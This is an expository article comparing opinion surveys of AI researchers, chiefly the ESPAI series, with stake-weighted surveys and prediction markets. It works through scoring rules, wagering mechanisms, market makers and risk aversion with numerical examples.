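# Prediction markets and stake-weighted surveys as alternatives to opinion surveys of AI researchers

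## Surveys of AI researchers and the proposal to add stakes

Opinion surveys of AI researchers ask them to estimate when AI will reach various abilities and how good or bad the consequences may be. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys that asked about human-level machines, the earliest from 1972. Respondents receive a flat fee or nothing, whether their forecasts prove right or wrong.

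Two alternatives to opinion surveys add a stake, meaning money or points that a person gains or loses depending on what happens. In a stake-weighted survey, each respondent divides a fixed budget of stakes among the questions, and larger stakes count for more in the result. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.

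### Who answers, and for what pay

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full method for the 2023 edition. The researchers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. From a list of about 21,800 names, they found working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to limit how much strong views on AI risk affected people's decisions to take part.

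Each respondent could collect $50 or send an equivalent sum to charity. The team decided on this after a pilot in which they offered the fee to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, and the paid group had a substantially higher response rate. They estimate that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the survey, which is equivalent to nearly $190 an hour. The payment depended only on taking part, so someone who typed the first numbers that came to mind earned the same $50 as someone who had thought about the question for years.

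Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, including some about four of 39 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or wiring a new house. The survey also randomly assigned different wordings of the same question. For questions about timing, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves with equal weight.

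AI Impacts has now published the 2024 results, which were still pending in October 2025, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 who answered the year before. According to the title, respondents found advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 edition is still the one that outsiders have critiqued in detail.

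### Answers that move with the wording

ESPAI randomly varied the wording of its questions, and the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked in how many years the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed years and asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups were estimating points on the same curve, but their answers differed widely for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away.

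The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found it in a separate 2019 survey. They report that asking about fixed probabilities shortened timelines by 57%, but that figure comes from a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which implies a cut of about 43%.

A second comparison gives a wider gap. Some respondents were asked about HLMI, which covers all tasks, and others about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

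In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know why the answers to the HLMI and automation questions are 69 years apart, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the automation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation look harder. Some may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to think only about feasibility. If that last explanation is right, part of the 69-year gap comes from misreading the question, and the respondents are less inconsistent than they look. No similar misreading explains the gap between the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers.

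Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, and one gave both. Adamczewski proposed treating the two questions as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight, using the median respondent instead of the mean. This method gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

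The pooled curve is a fairer headline than 2047 alone, but 2073 is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers, and no respondent gave it as a considered view. Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence in the choice of median over mean. The spread of answers may be the more useful part of the reanalysis. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

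The largest wording effect comes from outside ESPAI. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often cite the result as if the respondents were AI researchers. Some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that these answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the ordinary format. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. ESPAI's median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power is 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question, so it matters a good deal whether researchers would respond to the format in the same way.

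In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace argues that people with minuscule estimates would not have answered 5%. Someone who felt limited to whole numbers would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to read as a clumsy way of expressing one in a million. And researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI, and so had presumably encountered other small probabilities, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

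These are decent arguments against the idea that people round tiny probabilities up. They are weaker against the possibility that most people have no number in mind until they see the answer scale, in which case the format partly determines both the 5% and the one in 20 million answers. Grace, who knew of no repeat of the experiment, is right that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. ESPAI already randomises its wordings, so it could try the "1 in X" format on AI researchers themselves with little extra effort.

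### A defence and a different kind of objection

Much of Grace's *FAQ* addresses a more familiar worry, that people alarmed about AI are more likely to reply, and its defence is strong. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit on seeing the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome.

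A 15% response rate could distort the results in other ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, raises the opposite possibility, that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace's team compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. People who worked in industry were also under-represented. These gaps may not bias the result much, since citation counts showed no significant link with HLMI forecasts, but some of the best-placed people are the most likely to be missing.

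Grace's *FAQ* calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. It gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. Second, any AI policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

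O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for forecasts. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in a science. They ran their own survey in mid-2024, without paying respondents, and analyzed 4,260 responses. In an open question, they asked each researcher what one thing worried them most. About 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk.

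That 3% does not contradict ESPAI's 5% median. A researcher can give human extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about faked videos, which already exist. ESPAI's data are public and show a very wide range of answers, so the objection that the survey hides disagreement applies better to how others quote it. A newspaper that reduces the answers of 2,778 people to "2047" leaves the disagreement out. Attaching stakes to the questions would not satisfy O'Donovan and colleagues, because the result would still be a probability.

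The two teams also give different response rates for the UCL survey, 4% according to Grace and 7.6% according to O'Donovan and colleagues, because they count different things. Of the 99,516 people on the mailing list, 7.6% started the questionnaire, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. ESPAI's figure for people who finished is 14%, which is higher than either team's figure for the UCL survey, so Grace's comparison is still correct.

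### What stakes are meant to cure

The idea of making scientists bet goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's 1995 article "Could Gambling Save Science?" Hanson complained that academic life tends to reward being popular over being right. As a remedy, Hanson proposed a market in which anyone could bet on disputed scientific claims, with the odds giving a public, up-to-date measure of the consensus. People who disagreed with the consensus could bet against it and would profit if later evidence supported their view.

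Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts. If a contract that pays $1 if a robot wires a new house unaided by the end of 2030 sells for 20 cents, the price implies a probability of about 20%. Resolution means settling a question by criteria fixed in advance. For example, ESPAI's question about beating professional testers at all Atari games could resolve as yes in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% on a hundred occasions is right on about seventy of them. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

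Stakes are meant, first, to reduce careless answers from AI researchers. If the reward depends on being right, a respondent has a reason to spend longer than 16 minutes. This applies to both markets and stake-weighted surveys, provided that the payment formula makes honesty the best strategy. It is uncertain how common careless answers are. In 2023, 206 ESPAI respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as time went on, which is impossible for a milestone that stays reached once it is reached. These sets made up only about 3% of the answers on timing, but checking for such errors doesn't detect a plausible number that someone produced in four seconds.

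A separate complaint is that respondents can overstate their confidence, since someone who answers "100%" on a questionnaire risks no more than someone who answers "60%". Adamczewski reexamined the raw answers on whether machines could fully take over the work of a retail salesperson by 2073, and found that more than a quarter of the people asked for a probability said 100%. They may have meant it. A fixed budget of points would test this, because points staked on one question can't be staked on another. A market would test it more directly, because anyone certain of an event should be glad to pay 95 cents for a contract that will pay a dollar if it happens, at least if the payout is not decades away.

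ESPAI also gives equal weight to informed and uninformed respondents, though only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. With a budget, a specialist in language models who knows nothing about robot hands could skip the laundry question and stake everything on the coding ones. In a market, the same person could choose not to trade on laundry. Both designs depend on people knowing the limits of their knowledge, and a market also gives more influence to those with more money to risk. On the extinction questions, giving extra weight to people who have thought harder about the subject would probably leave ESPAI's numbers unchanged or raise them slightly, judging by such people's answers in 2023. It is unknown whether they would also stake the most.

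It is less clear that stakes would reduce the effect of wording. A careful, honest respondent can still be swayed by whether the question fixes the year or the probability. A market has some advantage because traders can see differently worded questions side by side. If "all tasks by 2050" sold for 50 cents and "all occupations by 2050" for 15, anyone who thought the two nearly equivalent would buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one, and the prices would move closer together. In ESPAI, different people answered the two questions, and nobody had any reason to reconcile the answers.

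Many of ESPAI's questions would need rewriting before anyone could stake money on them. HLMI is defined by what machines could do if someone built them, so a bet on it would be hard to settle. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in 2019, when they wanted to be able to check their respondents' forecasts later. They changed the milestones from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", which is easier to judge but changes the question somewhat, since a laboratory may be able to reach a milestone but choose not to pursue it.

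Hanson wrote about science in general. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for giving AI researchers a budget to stake, or for replacing ESPAI with a market among them, and no trial of either seems to exist. Grace's suggestion about money in the AI Impacts *FAQ* is to pay some respondents much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ, which would still be a flat fee. The survey already has money to offer, since by Grace's account the fees come to about $100,000. But the pilot showed that a guaranteed $50 brings people in, and replacing it with a prize that a researcher might win in ten years could easily lose them again.

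### Measuring a profession or forecasting the future

Arguments about ESPAI often conflate learning what AI researchers think with learning what will happen. Grace's first reason for running the survey, that it disproved the claim that nobody in the field was worried, is about what researchers think and would hold even if every forecast in the survey turned out wrong. The second reason, that policy needs the best available guess, is about what will happen.

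Measuring a profession's opinion and forecasting call for different survey designs. Measuring opinion requires a representative sample, independent answers, and one vote per person. A forecaster values these only if they improve accuracy, and would discard nine-tenths of the respondents if the remaining tenth had a better record. In a 2022 project that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100, while superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Each number can correctly measure its group's opinion, but they cannot both be good forecasts.

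Paying respondents for accuracy might improve a survey both as a forecast and as a measure of opinion, since a hasty answer is a poor guide to either. Weighting answers by stake may improve the forecast, but it discounts members of the profession who stake little, so the result no longer describes what the profession thinks. A market describes this even less well, because its price is a single number and cannot show a finding like ESPAI's that 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes. Traders also adjust to the price, so their views stop being independent, and many of them will not be AI researchers unless the organisers restrict entry.

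Researchers' beliefs about timelines are worth knowing even when they make for bad forecasts because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they may shape what researchers choose to work on. For that purpose, mistaken beliefs matter as much as accurate ones. The wording effects also suggest that expert opinion on some of these questions may be undefined or unstable, a possibility Adamczewski mentions in a footnote. Stakes would give respondents a motive to form a settled belief. That would probably improve the forecast, but the survey would then be recording a belief that respondents had formed because of the stakes.

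## How budgets, scoring rules and markets turn stakes into probabilities

Whether a stake reveals a respondent's probability depends on the payment rule. Under some rules, a researcher who is 90% sure will stake the same amount as one who is 60% sure.

Most of the calculations here start by assuming that respondents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings and like a coin flip for $100 as much as a sure $50. Few people are like this, and several results change when respondents also care about risk.

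### Even odds

Suppose an AI researcher has 100 credits to divide among three yes/no questions, on whether AI will reach specified milestones in coding, laundry folding and house wiring by 2030. Each credit wins a point if placed on the right answer and loses a point otherwise. The researcher thinks "yes" is 90% likely for coding, 70% for laundry and 50% for wiring. If p is the probability of yes, a credit on yes earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is 0.8 for coding, 0.4 for laundry and 0 for wiring. Because the hundredth credit on coding earns as much on average as the first, the researcher maximizes the expected score by putting all 100 on coding.

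A less confident colleague, with beliefs of 60%, 55% and 50%, expects 0.2, 0.1 and 0 points per credit but still puts every credit on coding. The organisers learn which question each person feels surest about and which answer they favour, but nothing about their views on laundry or wiring.

The economist P. J. Healy explains in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* how a menu of bets can reveal the probability someone assigns to an event. A choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 if it doesn't shows only whether that probability is above or below 50%. If the menu also includes a sure $75, only someone above 75% will bet on the event and only someone below 25% will bet against it. Adding more options narrows these ranges until each choice corresponds to a single probability.

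Paying people in proportion to the probability they state encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a survey asks for a probability q and pays q dollars if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to receive pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises with q whenever p is above 50%. A person who believes 60% therefore maximizes their expected payment by saying 100%. A survey with this rule would add to the "100%" answers that Adamczewski found on retail sales, and many of the new ones would come from people who were far from certain.

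### Votes that get dearer

A better rule makes each extra vote on a question cost more than the last. In the quadratic version, v votes cost v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each vote still wins or loses one point, and each person must spend all 100 credits.

The respondent now wants to spread the votes. Under the best allocation, a further credit would earn the same on every question, so the votes are proportional to 2p − 1. For the researcher with beliefs of 90%, 70% and 50%, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.4 to 0, which gives about 8.9 votes on coding, 4.5 on laundry and none on wiring. The votes on coding use 80 credits and those on laundry use 20.

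For the colleague with beliefs of 60%, 55% and 50%, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.1 to 0, the same as before, so the votes are again 8.9, 4.5 and 0. The organisers can see that both people are twice as far from 50% on coding as on laundry, but they can't tell 90% from 60%. A budget that people must spend reveals relative confidence but not probability, because credits have no use outside the survey. Someone who spends a credit on one question gives up only what it could have earned on their other questions, which is very little if they are unsure about everything.

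Letting people keep unspent credits fixes this if the credits are worth something. If each unspent credit converts into a tenth of a point at the end, v votes bring an average net gain of (2p − 1)v − v²/10, which is highest at v = 5(2p − 1). The confident researcher buys 4 votes on coding and 2 on laundry and keeps 80 credits. The colleague buys 1 vote on coding and half a vote on laundry and keeps 98.75. The organisers can recover each belief by starting at 50% and adding ten percentage points per vote.

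The budget also has to be big enough for respondents to express certainty on every question. A respondent who is certain of an answer spends 25 credits on 5 votes, so 100 credits cover four questions at most, just enough for the four tasks that ESPAI showed to each person. With ten questions, a very sure respondent could run out of credits, and the votes would again show relative confidence.

If the organisers don't want to pay for leftover credits, they could add a question with a known probability, such as whether a ball drawn from an urn with 75 red balls and 25 white ones will be red. With this fourth question, the confident researcher puts 7.8 votes on coding and 4.9 on the urn, while the colleague puts 3.7 on coding and 9.1 on the urn. Since everyone has the same belief about the urn, each person's votes on it set the scale for their other votes. This only works for people who treat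 the urn and the milestone alike.

### Proper scoring rules

The version with saleable credits is equivalent to the Brier score, because someone's net gain on a question is 2.5 points minus ten times the Brier score of the probability implied by their votes. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, credits the statistician Leonard Savage with the general point that choosing a quantity from a price schedule is equivalent to reporting a probability to a scoring rule.

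A scoring rule is proper if people get the highest expected score by stating their true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes p and states q expects a Brier score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the person's report, and it is zero when q = p. The logarithmic rule is also proper. It pays b × ln(r), where r is the probability the person gave to the actual outcome and b sets the size of the payments.

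The same algebra shows that the incentive is weak when a respondent's answer is close to their belief. If ESPAI replaced its flat $50 with $50 minus $50 times the Brier score on one question, a respondent who believes 70% but says 80% would earn 50 cents less on average than if they had said 70%. Being off by 30 points would cost $4.50. This might deter people from typing random numbers, but it gives them little reason to work out whether they believe 70% or 75%.

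### Betting into a common pool

In pooled or parimutuel betting, the usual system at racecourses, the respondents fund the payouts themselves, whereas the organisers fund them in the methods described so far. Respondents bet on yes or no, and the winners share the whole pool in proportion to their bets. The fraction of the pool bet on yes serves as the price.

How well this works depends heavily on the bettors' attitude to risk. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that a risk-neutral bettor puts everything on one side. If the pool is evenly split, a risk-neutral bettor who thinks yes is 60% likely places the same bet as one who thinks it is 90% likely. Their best choice also depends on how much other people will bet, which they don't yet know.

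The picture changes if bettors have logarithmic utility, meaning that they value each doubling of their money equally. Gamblers know the resulting strategy as Kelly betting, and over a long series of bets it makes wealth grow fastest. Let a bettor put a fraction a of their budget on yes and the rest on no. If the bettor is too small to shift the price, the part of expected utility that they control is

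p × ln(a) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − a)

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with a as the report, so the best choice is a = p. Someone who thinks yes is 80% likely puts 80% of their budget on yes and 20% on no.

The price is then the average belief weighted by budget. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves this for markets in general. If a sceptic gives a milestone a 20% chance, an agnostic 50% and an enthusiast 80%, the price with equal budgets is 50%. If the enthusiast has three times as much money as each of the others, the price is (20 + 50 + 3 × 80) / 5, or 62%.

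When the question resolves, money moves to the people who gave the outcome a higher probability than the market price. In an example with budgets of 10, 10 and 30, a sceptic, an agnostic and an enthusiast give a milestone probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, so the price is 62%. If the milestone arrives, each person's budget is multiplied by their belief and divided by 0.62, which leaves the sceptic with 3.2, the agnostic with 8.1 and the enthusiast with 38.7. If they then bet on a similar question with the same beliefs, the price will be 71%, although nobody has changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this shift follows Bayes' rule exactly, with each person's share of the money as the prior probability that they are the one to trust.

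They also prove that, over any series of questions, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. A forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If ESPAI's 2,778 respondents started with equal shares, the limit would be 7.9 in total, or 0.2 per question over the survey's 39 tasks. By comparison, someone who always says 50% has a log loss of 0.69 per question. The guarantee is therefore useful, but only if people's winnings carry over from each question to the next. In a survey where everyone stakes a budget on one afternoon, the organisers calculate the average before any money has changed hands.

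### A stated probability with a wager attached

A parimutuel bet mixes up what a person believes with how much they want to risk. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, separate the two by asking each person for a probability and a wager. All wagers go into a pot, and once the question resolves each person receives

wager × (1 + own score − wager-weighted mean score)

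The score can come from any proper scoring rule with values from 0 to 1. The simplest choice is 1 minus the Brier score.

If the same three people wager 10, 10 and 30 and the milestone arrives, the sceptic scores 0.36, the agnostic 0.75 and the enthusiast 0.96. The weighted mean score is 0.798, so the sceptic receives 10 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.798), or about 5.6. The table compares the payoffs with those from the pool of logarithmic bettors.

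| | Wager | Probability of yes | Pool, if yes | Pool, if no | Scored wager, if yes | Scored wager, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10 | 20% | 3.2 | 21.1 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Agnostic | 10 | 50% | 8.1 | 13.2 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Enthusiast | 30 | 80% | 38.7 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 24.1 |

The payoffs always add up to 50, so the organisers need no prize money. A risk-neutral person with a settled belief does best by reporting it honestly, whatever the others do. Raising one's own score also raises the mean, but never by enough to cancel the gain. Entering under several names doesn't help, because three wagers of 10 on 80% earn the same in total as one wager of 30. Lambert and colleagues prove that, among rules with smooth payouts, only this family rewards honest reports, always pays out exactly what it takes in, treats everyone alike, gives no advantage to using false names, and prevents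 anyone from profiting in expectation from someone else's improvement.

One advantage for a survey of AI researchers is that the organisers get everyone's probability as well as their wager. They can report the wager-weighted 62%, the plain average of 50%, or the whole spread from 20% to 80%. The rule also works for dates. If the survey asked for a median arrival year between 2027 and 2077, the score would be 1 minus one-fiftieth of the error in years, so someone who said 2040 would score 0.8 if the milestone arrived in 2050. The organisers would have to decide how to handle milestones that haven't arrived by 2077.

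One drawback is that the stakes are lower than they look, because fewer than 5 of the 50 units in the pot change hands if the answer is yes, and about 6 if it is no. Nobody can more than double their wager, so a lone researcher who correctly predicts something everyone else thinks impossible gets a modest reward. Lambert and colleagues offer a variant without the cap, but it is not strictly truthful.

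The rule can also reward people who know nothing about the question. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when bettors disagree, a newcomer can make a guaranteed profit by reporting a probability between theirs. In the example, a fourth person who wagers 10 and reports 62% gains 0.48 whether or not the milestone is reached. The newcomer needs some idea of what the others will report, which would be easy to get in a repeated survey that publishes its averages.

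Confidentiality is another difficulty, since some researchers may not want colleagues or employers to know their forecasts. Because the payoffs add up to the pot, everyone else could combine their payoffs and work out what the remaining person received. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) proves that no useful wagering rule can pay out exactly what it takes in and also keep reports private in a strong sense. It proposes adding randomness and making payouts equal wagers only on average.

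Lambert and colleagues left open how real people would behave under their rule. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) extends the rule to forecasts by language models.

### A market maker that always trades

Ordinary prediction markets let people respond to each other's bets, but they need at least two willing traders. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, gives the example of a topic on which one person is informed and everyone else knows they are not. Nobody will trade with the informed person, so the price never reflects what that person knows. Even in a busier market, rational people should wonder why someone is so keen to take the other side of their bet.

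Hanson's solution is the logarithmic market scoring rule. A sponsor pays for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after every purchase. If traders so far hold Y shares that pay $1 on yes and N shares that pay $1 on no, then

cost = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

price of yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which their purchase raises the cost function. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes it take more money to move the price. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, consider this cost-function form the most natural to implement.

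Let b be 100. The price is 50% before any shares are sold, and to move it to 80%, a trader must buy 100 × ln(4), or 138.6 shares, for 100 × ln(2.5), or $91.60. The average price is about 66 cents because the price of a share rises from 50 to 80 cents as the trader buys. The trader collects $138.60 if the event happens, for a profit of $47, and loses the $91.60 if it doesn't.

A trader who thinks the probability is 80% expects to gain $19.30 from this purchase. A trader who thinks it is only 65% would lose $1.50 on average by pushing the price to 80%, but would gain $4.60 by stopping at 65%. Risk-neutral traders who trade only once therefore move the price to their own estimate. Those who can trade again later may be tempted to bluff or hold back what they know.

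Each trader in effect collects the logarithmic score for the new price and pays the score for the old one. If the next trader moves the price from 80% to 60%, they gain $69.30 if the answer is no and lose $28.80 if it is yes. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the final one, however many people trade. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln(2), or $69.30, but if it opens at 10% and the event happens, the loss can reach $230.

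By these formulas, the $100,000 that ESPAI spends on fees could cover the worst-case loss on 39 yes/no markets, one per task, with b at about 3,700. Moving one of those prices from 50% to 80% would cost a trader nearly $3,400. A researcher with only $50 to spend could move it from 50% to 50.7%, whatever they knew. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) offers a partial remedy in which traders deposit what they can afford and state their full belief. The price moves only part of the way towards that belief, but the organisers would at least have a record of it.

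The logarithmic version also suits questions that depend on one another. Hanson shows that a bet on one event, conditional on a second, does not change the price of the second event. An economist could bet that labour will be fully automated by 2050 if HLMI arrives by 2047, without taking a position on whether HLMI will arrive by then. Covering every combination of the questions does not increase the sponsor's maximum expected loss, though computing the prices can become very hard.

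### When risk matters

Most people dislike risk when the sums are large, which makes their bets a less accurate measure of their beliefs. In Healy's menu, a risk-neutral person takes the $100 bet over the sure $75 once they are more than 75% confident. Someone who values money by its square root would have to be 87% confident. The organisers would see the cautious choice and wrongly infer that the person was less confident.

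In a market, risk-averse traders stop buying before the price reaches the probability they believe. Chen and Pennock give the general formula for where they stop, which weights each outcome's probability by the value to the trader of an extra dollar in that outcome. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility and $200 in total believes the probability of yes is 80%, and faces the market maker with b at 100. As they buy, they have less money if the answer is no, so an extra dollar in that outcome is worth more to them. They stop when the price reaches about 71%. With $10,000 they would go to nearly 80%, so the same belief moves the price further when the trader is richer.

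Healy lists three remedies. The organisers can keep the payments small, since people are nearly risk-neutral about a dollar or two, but this further weakens an already weak incentive. They can estimate each person's attitude to risk and correct for it, which requires asking more questions. Or they can pay in lottery tickets, with a better score giving a better chance of a fixed prize. Dislike of risk then no longer matters, because the only possible outcomes are the prize or nothing.

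Lottery tickets seem the best fit for a large survey, because a few prizes of several thousand dollars would attract more attention than thousands of payments that differ by cents. They assume that people treat a 60% chance of an 80% chance as a 48% chance. Healy describes the general experimental evidence for this assumption as negative, with scoring rules as an exception. It may be best not to explain the formula. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites an experiment in which people reported more accurately when told only that honesty would maximise their expected payment.

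### What a price measures

A price of 60 cents matches the traders' average belief if they have logarithmic utility and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Otherwise, the common practice of reading the price as an average belief can be badly wrong.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), by the economist Charles Manski, shows that a market price can differ widely from traders' average belief. Suppose that all traders are risk-neutral and have equal budgets, which they stake in full. At a price of 60 cents, a dollar buys 1.67 yes shares or 2.5 no shares, so the two sides match only if 60% of the traders buy yes. The price therefore shows that 60% of traders put the probability above 60%, but not how far above. If those buyers all put it at 61% and everyone else puts it at 0%, the average belief is 37%. If the buyers are certain of yes and everyone else puts the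 probability at 59%, the average is 84%. In general, a price of π is compatible with any average between π² and 2π − π².

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that the price equals the mean belief under certain conditions, including logarithmic utility, and is usually close to it under many other plausible attitudes to risk. The example of the sceptic, agnostic and enthusiast is consistent with this. With budgets of 10, 10 and 30, they would settle on a price of 60% if they were risk-neutral and 62% if they had logarithmic utility.

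Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to be right about ordinary questions, since real traders rarely stake everything they own on one contract. But the gap between the price and the average belief depends on how much traders' beliefs vary, and AI researchers disagree enormously about when automation will come. A market price would therefore be a less certain guide to their average belief about automation than to traders' average belief about, say, next month's inflation figure.

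With an automated market maker and traders who have plenty of money, the price matches the belief of whoever traded last and need not resemble an average. It is a good forecast if the last trader learned from all the earlier ones, but a poor one if they stubbornly ignored them.

### Knowledge or boldness

Theory gives only limited support to the hope behind stake-weighted surveys that people who stake more also know more. Under the rule of Lambert and colleagues, anyone who expects to make a profit expects a larger one from a larger wager, so risk-neutral people should wager all they can, and their wagers would then show only the size of their budgets. In their 2008 paper, Lambert and colleagues assume that people choose their wagers before their predictions, and they acknowledge in a footnote that more confident people may want to wager more.

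All three people in the example also expect to profit, even though their gains and losses must sum to zero. By their own beliefs, the sceptic expects to gain 2.3, the agnostic 0.7 and the enthusiast 2.7. Those who disagree most with the others expect the largest gains. A large wager is therefore a sign that someone thinks the others are wrong, and both experts and cranks may think so.

Beygelzimer and colleagues do describe a case in which stakes reflect knowledge. Cautious bettors often stake only a fraction of what the Kelly strategy recommends. This is equivalent to averaging their own belief with the market's, with the fraction as the weight on their own. Someone who has seen few relevant facts should choose a low fraction, so each person's influence on the price depends on their wealth times their confidence in their own judgement. If the enthusiast with 30 credits uses a fraction of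 one third while the others bet the full Kelly amount, the price falls from 62% to 50%. But this weighting relies on each person's own assessment of how much they know.

Markets tend to correct for people who overrate themselves, because those people lose money and with it their influence, but the correction can be slow. Suppose two logarithmic bettors face a series of events that each have a 70% chance. One always says 70%, while the other always says 80% and starts with three times as much money. On average, the two have equal influence only after about 39 questions have resolved. ESPAI has 39 tasks, but many of them may take decades to resolve.

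One alternative is to ask people how likely their answer is to be right and pay them for the accuracy of that estimate too. Pęski and Stewart show how this can backfire. Imagine a survey that pays $10 for naming the correct decade for a milestone. It also asks for the chance that this guess is correct, and pays $50 minus $50 times the Brier score of that estimate. A respondent who gives the 2030s and the 2040s a 50% chance each expects $42.50 from answering honestly. They would get a certain $50 by naming the 1990s and stating a 0% chance of being right. The remedy is to ask instead about something that rises and falls with the reward for the original answer, such as how much the respondent expects to earn from it.

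### When finding out takes effort

Researchers may be able to improve their forecasts by reading papers or running tests, but they need a reason to spend the time. In a survey that pays $50 minus $50 times the Brier score, a day's work that would move a person's belief from 50% to either 80% or 20% would raise their expected payment by $4.50. At the rate ESPAI pays its median respondent, that covers less than a minute and a half of that work.

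In the market with b at 3,700, the same discovery would earn the first person to make it about $710, assuming they had enough money to trade on it. The next person to make it would earn nothing. A survey spreads its payments over all respondents, while a market concentrates them on whoever moves the price in the right direction. This favours markets when the useful facts are hard to find and only one person needs to find them.

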